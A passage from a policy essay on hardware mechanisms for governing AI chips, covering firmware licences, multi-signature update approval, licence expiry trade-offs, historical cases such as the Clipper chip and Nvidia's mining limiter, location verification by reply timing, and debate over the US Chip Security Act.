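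This may be tolerable if obsolescence is gradual, since operators replace AI chips every few years. To guard against a sudden break, Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block in the same chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, and others a secret key shared with the issuer. A third kind would use no cryptography but would store 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to include the correct values of 50 of them.

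A chip needs nearly all its blocks to work, so an attacker who broke one algorithm still couldn't use the chip. But if the issuer loses one of the keys, an honest owner can't use it either. Petrie recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

Petrie also recommends different licence keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all. This is awkward with permanent, hardwired keys, because they are part of the pattern the factory prints on the chip, and the factory would have to alter that pattern for each batch.

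### Three signatures out of five

Suppose five states control updates and any three signatures are enough. In Petrie and Aarne's sketch, the chip ignores duplicate signatures and those from anyone outside the five, and accepts the update once it has three valid ones. If one state loses its key, the other four can still approve updates, and a thief with a single key can't approve one alone.

Any three of the five states can change the rules without the other two. Petrie and Aarne would also allow an update to change who approves later updates, so three colluding states could first remove the other two as approvers permanently. Three absent or unwilling states could also block an urgent repair, even one for a flaw in every chip that let its owner switch off the meter.

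Raising the number of signatures makes collusion harder and blocking easier:

| Signatures required | States needed to change the rules | States needed to block a repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of five states is unable to sign on 5% of days because of holidays, broken equipment or a lost key. If these problems are independent, a system that needs all five signatures can't approve anything on 23% of days, compared with about 0.1% for a system that needs any three. Political refusals are less likely to be independent, because allies may well refuse together.

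Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others. Four states might have to approve new code, for example, while three could adjust a compute limit within an agreed range. It would make sense to require the most signatures for changes to the list of approvers.

Aarne and Petrie focus on a small group of major states or blocs that must all agree to any change in a chip's rules. They expect major states to insist on a veto, because otherwise a majority could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. The drawback is that the approver least worried about AI could then block new restrictions.

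A veto is especially powerful when firmware expires, because all the chips would lock if the states couldn't agree on the next version. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of states extend the current version. But if one signature were enough, a state could publicly approve a strict new version and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres.

Requiring a majority for extensions would make this harder. Another remedy is to keep each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and can't sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. A related idea is to require several parties to approve a training run before it starts. Ansari found no prototype of this and lists an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved problems.

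### How long a 30-day licence lasts

Suppose each licence lasts 30 calendar days and the issuer renews it on the last day. If thieves take a chip at a random time and the issuer finds out immediately, the chip will run for another 15 days on average and 30 at most. If the owner helps the thieves, the issuer may keep sending licences until an inspector notices that the chip is gone. With inspections every 90 days, the chip could run for almost 120 days.

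Renewal on the last day leaves no margin for an outage at the issuer. If the licences in a cluster of 100,000 chips expire on different days, about 3,300 chips will stop each day, starting on the first day of the outage. A training run that needs every chip will stop almost at once.

The issuer could instead renew all the licences every ten days. Each chip would always have at least 20 days left, so the cluster could survive a 20-day outage. But a diverted chip would also run for at least 20 days. In general, if a licence lasts *L* days and the issuer renews it every *R* days:

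longest outage that every chip is sure to survive = *L* − *R*

running time of a diverted chip after its last renewal = between *L* − *R* and *L*

More frequent renewal narrows the second range. But from inside the chip, a refused renewal looks the same as a broken connection, so a diverted chip will always run for at least as long as the outage that legitimate chips must survive.

A thirty-day licence is probably too long for a treaty. The training run in the earlier example takes 29 days, so a state that left the agreement just after a renewal could finish the run. A seven-day licence renewed daily would stop the run about a quarter of the way through and still allow for a six-day outage. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as backup.

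These calculations assume that the licence survives a loss of power, but in both of Petrie's designs the chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power. This protects well against a thief who has to unplug the chip to move it, if its memory holds no unused licences, but not against a government that takes over a running data centre. It also makes honest operators more vulnerable, since a short power cut during an outage at the issuer could stop the whole cluster until the issuer recovered.

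A chip could slow down rather than shut down when its licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic, partly because it disrupts other work on the same system, and proposes slowing chips by degrees. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1% of its normal performance. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would have the computing power of about 1,000 normal ones, which might keep a few essential services running but would be of little use for training a frontier model.

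### Repairs and hidden controls

An update that repairs a meter arrives the same way as one that secretly copies a developer's model. The signatures show who approved the update, but not what it does or what else the approvers have signed. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a state has not signed some other update would probably require evidence from every device that holds the state's key.

One way to reassure owners is a ratchet, under which the rules can only become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie point out that voluntary updates have much the same effect, since owners can decline any update that makes them worse off. But a ratchet would rule out new restrictions even if someone discovered a new danger. It could also prevent repairs, because an owner who benefits from a faulty meter has no reason to fix it.

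Another possibility is a permanent set of minimum rights. When its current rules expired, a chip would fall back to a basic mode for small computations, which no government could take away. This would make a veto less alarming. But Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a flaw in the basic mode without the owner's cooperation. Aarne and Petrie consider the idea too difficult for early versions.

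Open designs let outsiders look for hidden controls. Aarne and Petrie think a guarantee processor could build on OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 (an open-source core for an operating system), although such projects typically have limited resources. People have long speculated that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two published encryption standards, so publishing a design doesn't remove every suspicion. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states develop the design together and justify each choice.

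If that is impossible, each of two rival blocs could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden control would then have to get past both processors. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises overhead from 5% to 10%, which seems acceptable. But either bloc could stop the device by making its processor give a different output.

Updates must preserve the chip's records too. Suppose a guarantee processor has counted 6 × 10¹⁹ operations when its firmware changes. If the new version starts from zero, the update erases the record of that work. If the owner can keep an old copy running beside the new one, each might report only half of the total. The same problems arise when a protected program moves to a replacement chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) lists single-instance enforcement, which stops a protected program from running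 in several copies, among the hardware defences against secret large-scale use of AI, and credits it to 2025 work by Vasileiadis and colleagues. A trustworthy operation counter would need a similar safeguard.

### What a rehearsal could settle

Most of the technical parts use familiar engineering. Devices already check signed firmware and reject old versions, and checking for three signatures is easy. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept for firmware licences would take about three months and a more robust version about six. More study makes sense on how to prevent secret double signing and how to move records safely between versions, because those designs are still incomplete.

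The institutions need a rehearsal, in which five real agencies could spend a year managing updates and licences for a few hundred ordinary servers. The organisers could announce a serious flaw on a public holiday and measure how long it takes to get three signatures. They could also tell one agency that someone has stolen its key, shut down the licence issuer for a week, or cut the power at an isolated site. None of this requires a secure enclosure or a new chip. ICANN had to postpone its first key replacement even though almost everyone involved wanted it to work, so agencies with conflicting interests should expect some unforeseen problems.

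Engineers could use simulated requests to test whether a licence issuer could serve a million chips, which a rehearsal with a few hundred servers would not show. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* includes among its open questions how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips and how much work each licence should allow.

It treats who should issue licences as mainly a policy question. No experiment can decide who should issue them, whether each major power should have a veto, or whether chips should keep running when governments disagree. Ansari expects many states to reject any system that lets one party disable their chips remotely, however well it works. A rehearsal might show that requiring unanimous approval delays urgent repairs by two weeks, but a state that fears its rivals more than it fears unrepaired flaws could reasonably insist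 on unanimity anyway.

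## What earlier hardware controls showed once they were built

Nobody has yet put a full governance mechanism into AI chips, but companies and governments have built related controls and seen how they held up. Four cases are especially relevant:

| Case | Purpose | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip, 1993 | Let US authorities decrypt calls | A researcher with a prototype | A way round it within a year |
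| Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021 | Slow cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards | Miners, for profit | Fully defeated in about 14 months |
| Intel On Demand, 2023 | Sell features already in the processor | Customers with little reason to attack | No well-known break |
| HACMS, 2010s | Keep hackers out of drones and a helicopter | Hired attackers | The rebuilt software held |

### A researcher tests the Clipper chip

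In April 1993, the US government announced Clipper, a chip that encrypted phone calls with a strong secret cipher but let investigators with a court order decrypt them. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) explains how it worked. At the start of a call, each chip sent a 128-bit field containing its serial number (32 bits), an encrypted copy of the call's key (80 bits) and a check value (16 bits). Two agencies each held a share of the key needed to decrypt that copy. To stop users from leaving the field out, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field with a valid check value.

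Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T, which was putting Clipper into a telephone device. The National Security Agency (NSA), which had designed the system, gave him a prototype card with a closely related chip and agreed to let him publish the results. Blaze confirmed that the check value was too short by sending data to the card and seeing what it accepted, without opening the tamper-resistant hardware that protected the chip's secrets. The check value had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false fields until the chip accepted one by chance. Two people could then use the strong cipher while the authorities received a useless field.

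The flaw was simple enough to find on paper, and the NSA had told researchers how long the check value was. But the agency had classified most of the other details, so outsiders needed a device to find out whether some further safeguard would stop the attack. Clipper therefore supports giving outsiders early prototypes more than it supports longer study, though publishing the whole design might have worked as well.

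The designers had the whole design and may already have known about the flaw. In its June 1994 *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, the government's standards agency, NIST, wrote that its researchers had accepted that a user willing to take enough trouble could defeat the feature. It added that Blaze's method took 28 minutes, too long for setting up a phone call. That delay is a reasonable defence for phone calls but a poor one for email, which can wait half an hour. Dorothy Denning, a member of the team that evaluated Clipper for the government, told The New York Times (1994) that the flaw did not undermine the system. Both sides agreed on what the chip did but disagreed about the threat model.

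Blaze finished the paper in April 1994, a year after the announcement. The production version of the card was still to come, and Blaze (1994), in *Paper available via ftp*, expected it to differ somewhat from the prototype. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, describe further attacks on Clipper and on rival designs.

Clipper would probably have failed even without these attacks. The government couldn't make Americans use it, so it offered manufacturers easier export rules if they adopted it. AT&T was the only company to make a full product, which cost more than $1,000 when software encryption was becoming almost free. NIST itself pointed out that anyone with something to hide could use another device. Blaze thinks these problems, along with the danger of storing so many keys, made the plan unworkable however well the chip was designed. Neither a proof nor a prototype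 of the chip would have solved them.

### Nvidia tries to slow down miners

Nvidia's mining limiter is the closest thing to workload classification that a company has sold in large numbers. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying gaming cards faster than Nvidia could supply them. That February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060, which checked for signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed when it found them. Nvidia said a secure handshake between the card's driver, chip and start-up firmware would stop people from removing the limit.

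Within a month, Nvidia accidentally disabled the mining limiter on some machines by releasing a test driver that contained code meant for internal development. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it. In May 2021, Nvidia began selling cards with a revised limiter. By August, mining software could get about 70% of full speed from them, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed.

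The accidental release resulted from a failure in how Nvidia prepared and released its software, which a rehearsal might have exposed. Studying the classifier would not have prevented the accident, because the classifier worked. Paid attackers could have found the evasion before launch, but Nvidia learned about it from its customers after selling millions of cards.

The limiter also made Nvidia a target. A criminal group that broke into the company's network in February 2022 demanded that Nvidia remove it, and leaked stolen data that included certificates for signing Windows software. Other criminals then used the certificates to make malware look genuine. The certificates did not protect the chips' firmware, but a verifier should expect people to try to steal the keys that do.

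Nvidia's job was in one way easier than a treaty verifier's would be, because Ethereum mining used a single public algorithm that miners could not change without producing wrong answers. An operator who wants to hide AI training can rewrite the code, as researchers did in recent experiments with disguised workloads. If Nvidia, with full control of the chip and driver, couldn't reliably recognise one fixed algorithm, recognising training is likely to be hard too.

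The limiter's job was harder in other ways. It had to react immediately on a single card, while a monitor can gather evidence from thousands of chips over several days. Miners could also experiment freely without penalty. A state bound by a treaty would have more money and skill, but each failed attempt might alert an inspector. Nvidia had only modest reasons to keep fighting miners, since it earned money from them as well as from gamers.

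In September 2022, four months after the full unlock, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. The workload that the limiter was built to recognise almost disappeared, so even an unbreakable limiter would have had little left to limit.

### Intel sells licences for parts of a chip

Intel On Demand uses licences much like those proposed for governance. Intel launched it in January 2023 to sell features already in its server processors, such as circuits that speed up encryption and compression. A customer buys a licence, loads a signed file made for one processor, and restarts the machine. The processor checks the file before turning the features on. Intel also designed a pay-as-you-go version, in which the processor records usage.

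In September 2021, well before the launch, Intel published the software that delivers the licences, so outside programmers could examine part of the system. Nobody appears to have published a way to get the features without paying.

This is fairly weak evidence about security, because customers would gain little by bypassing the control. Most are companies with contracts and auditors, and they can avoid the fee by buying a different processor. A state that needed 100,000 unrestricted AI chips would try much harder. The case does show that a chip maker can issue licences for individual devices as an ordinary product, so another demonstration of a signed licence would add little.

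Intel On Demand is less useful for working out how to handle licence failures and who should issue licences. If an On Demand licence fails, the customer still has a working processor, while a failed usage licence could stop an AI chip altogether. Intel makes the processor, sells the licence and holds the signing keys, so it never had to get rival governments to agree on an issuer.

### HACMS combines proof with attack

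Dalrymple cites DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) project as a reason for confidence in provably secure software. Its engineers worked on vehicles including a small quadcopter and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Hired attackers took control of the quadcopter when it ran its original software. The engineers then rebuilt the critical parts from components they could prove correct, including the seL4 operating-system core, and let the attackers try again.

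In the best-known test, in 2015, the attackers had six weeks and started with access to one part of the helicopter's computer. They could not reach the systems that controlled its flight.

The proofs ruled out whole classes of error, and the attackers could test whatever the proofs didn't cover. The engineers also had a baseline to compare the new version with, because they started with a system that the attackers could break.

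Researchers completed the first proof of seL4 in 2009, after long academic study of that one small component. The engineers who later worked on the helicopter would have had much less to build with if the proof hadn't existed. Their prototype, tested several years after the proof, showed that the component could protect a complicated machine outside a laboratory, which nobody could have known from the proof alone.

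HACMS provides good evidence for the software in a guarantee processor but almost none for the enclosure, because its attackers came in through software and could not take the computer apart. The proofs also assumed that the hardware worked as specified, and they did not cover information that leaks through timing. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws that let programs on many ordinary processors read data that should have been off limits, partly by measuring how long the processor took to fetch it. Formally verifying the software would not have prevented such leaks.

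### How a reply time limits distance

Location checks are closer to everyday use than any other mechanism for governing AI chips. Satellite positioning is a poor fit because its signals are easy to fake and often can't get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers explains. The usual proposal is instead to time a chip's replies to trusted servers, called landmarks.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so each millisecond allows about 100 kilometres of distance:

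greatest distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × reply time in milliseconds

Light travels about 50% faster in air than in optical fibre, so a cautious verifier would use 150 kilometres in case a smuggler set up a radio link.

If a landmark in Singapore challenges a chip in southern Malaysia and gets a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away by fibre, or 600 by the fastest possible route. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The verifier can therefore be sure that the chip isn't in China, provided its key has not been copied, even without knowing exactly where the chip is.

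A slow network can make a chip look suspicious even when it is where its owner says it is. If congestion delayed the reply to 25 milliseconds, the same check could no longer rule out Hainan. The verifier could send many challenges and use the fastest reply. More landmarks would also help, especially near borders. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a nearby landmark within about a millisecond to show that it wasn't in China.

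Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that people could easily send location signals through proxy networks or switch them off. Proxies can fool methods that guess a location from an internet address, but not methods that time the reply, because a detour delays it. Switching the signals off is a problem because the verifier can't tell a smuggled chip from one that has failed or is sitting in a warehouse. The article also points out that a company with ties to China might be using a chip in Singapore, which even a perfectly accurate location check can't detect.

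### From a demonstration to 100,000 chips

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, made an early case for timing checks that run entirely in software. It estimated that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and recommended that chip designers start experimenting. Others have since demonstrated timing checks on H100s. Alphabet reportedly uses something similar to find its own AI chips across its data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*), but unlike a smuggler, it wants the answer to be accurate.

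In 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that customers can use to prove the identity and location of their chips. The records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by 30 November 2026. On that day, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs.

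This is by far the largest trial of any mechanism discussed so far, though 100,000 chips are only about half a percent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. It is unclear how well the tool works against a dishonest owner. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America. Nvidia could learn a lot from these customers about slow networks and missing replies, but much less about forged replies unless it paid someone to try forging them.

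### What CSET found

The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET concluded that location checks could help enforce export controls by giving investigators leads and making smuggling more expensive, and that the cost of the checks would be "non-trivial" but feasible. It also warned that the checks have serious shortcomings that had received too little attention.

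CSET's researchers considered inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and three kinds of automatic location check. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only timing checks and in-person inspections met all four standards. The others were not secure enough, and some had further faults.

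The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of inspections and timing checks. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. Study can answer this kind of question at little expense, whereas no one could run that many real trials. But the simulations relied on assumed detection rates, and a working system might find fewer chips. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on the leads.

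Leads are useful even if many are wrong. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equal to about 2.2% of Epoch's worldwide total. For example, if 2.2% of a million chips had been diverted, and a check flagged half of those and 1% of the rest, it would flag 11,000 diverted chips and about 9,800 others, so slightly more than half of the leads would be correct. If only one chip in 10,000 had been diverted, about 99.5% of the leads would be false alarms. Smuggling is common enough to make an imperfect check worthwhile, but secret training runs may not be.

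CSET also recommends that an independent party certified by BIS run the landmarks, and that one body keep track of where every chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. Accurately measuring a chip's distance from a landmark is of little use if nobody knows who is responsible for the chip.

### "Untested", or easy for Nvidia?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the Act, that the company could do what the Act required, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview Foster gave MIT Technology Review in November. Foster recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this".

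Foster's account has weaknesses. Foster wants the bill to pass and said that Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But the CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", which supports Foster's account. Nvidia has also decided to make its own tool compulsory for some customers, so it is hard to call such checks "infeasible", at least for cooperative customers.

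"Untested" was a fairer description, because a demonstration can show that a chip answers a challenge but not how often the system would wrongly flag chips in 50 countries. Trade associations wanted the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before the law took effect. The CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. That is true of the demand as worded, but a requirement could start with a few countries or companies and expand if the results were good.

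In March 2026, a House committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The department could choose inspections, timing checks or other methods, and this wording would not require a technique that was infeasible. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones, which might give an owner time to move incriminating hardware.

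According to CSIS, an earlier version of the Act deferred more intrusive controls, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study and a review of how the first requirements had worked. Foster wants to go further and told MIT Technology Review about plans for a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs.

In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. It had been one of three chip bills under consideration in November. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the defence bill's text, released on 8 December,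 would tighten China's access to AI chips and that the House could vote on it within days.

### How much the comparison can bear

Location is an easier problem than any of the four questions about training, counting, tampering and keys. A verifier only needs to know roughly where a chip is, and the speed of light limits how far an owner can misstate its location. No similar physical limit applies to how well an operator can disguise a training run. The location check still relies on a key that the owner can't copy, so part of the tampering problem remains. Progress on location is therefore weak evidence of how soon anyone could trust a training meter.

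The attackers in past cases were mostly weaker than a state. One researcher with a borrowed card found Clipper's flaw, and miners got around the limiter for ordinary profits. These failures are more informative than the successes, because a state could presumably have defeated the same controls. Intel's apparently clean record and the six-week HACMS test are much weaker evidence of what would happen if a government spent years trying to break a control.

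These four cases are also a biased sample, because people write much more about controls that failed spectacularly than about those that quietly worked or that engineers abandoned after finding a flaw on paper. No one developed the same control twice, once with more study first and once with an early prototype. The cases can therefore suggest what tends to go wrong, but not how much time either approach would save.

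These cases give some reason to separate building from deploying. Testing a few Clipper-type cards cheaply exposed a serious flaw, while selling millions of cards with the mining limiter gave Nvidia's attackers a year to work on a product customers already had. People who want more study can fairly cite the limiter as a warning against deploying too early, but it is a much weaker argument against making 20 test devices and paying people to break them.

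CSET recommends letting companies use and test different methods of checking chips' locations before BIS decides whether to mandate one. That seems sensible, but companies would have little reason to look for ways to cheat their own systems. BIS could follow HACMS's example and hire attackers for the testing period, giving them real chips to hide and asking them to make the chips appear to be elsewhere.
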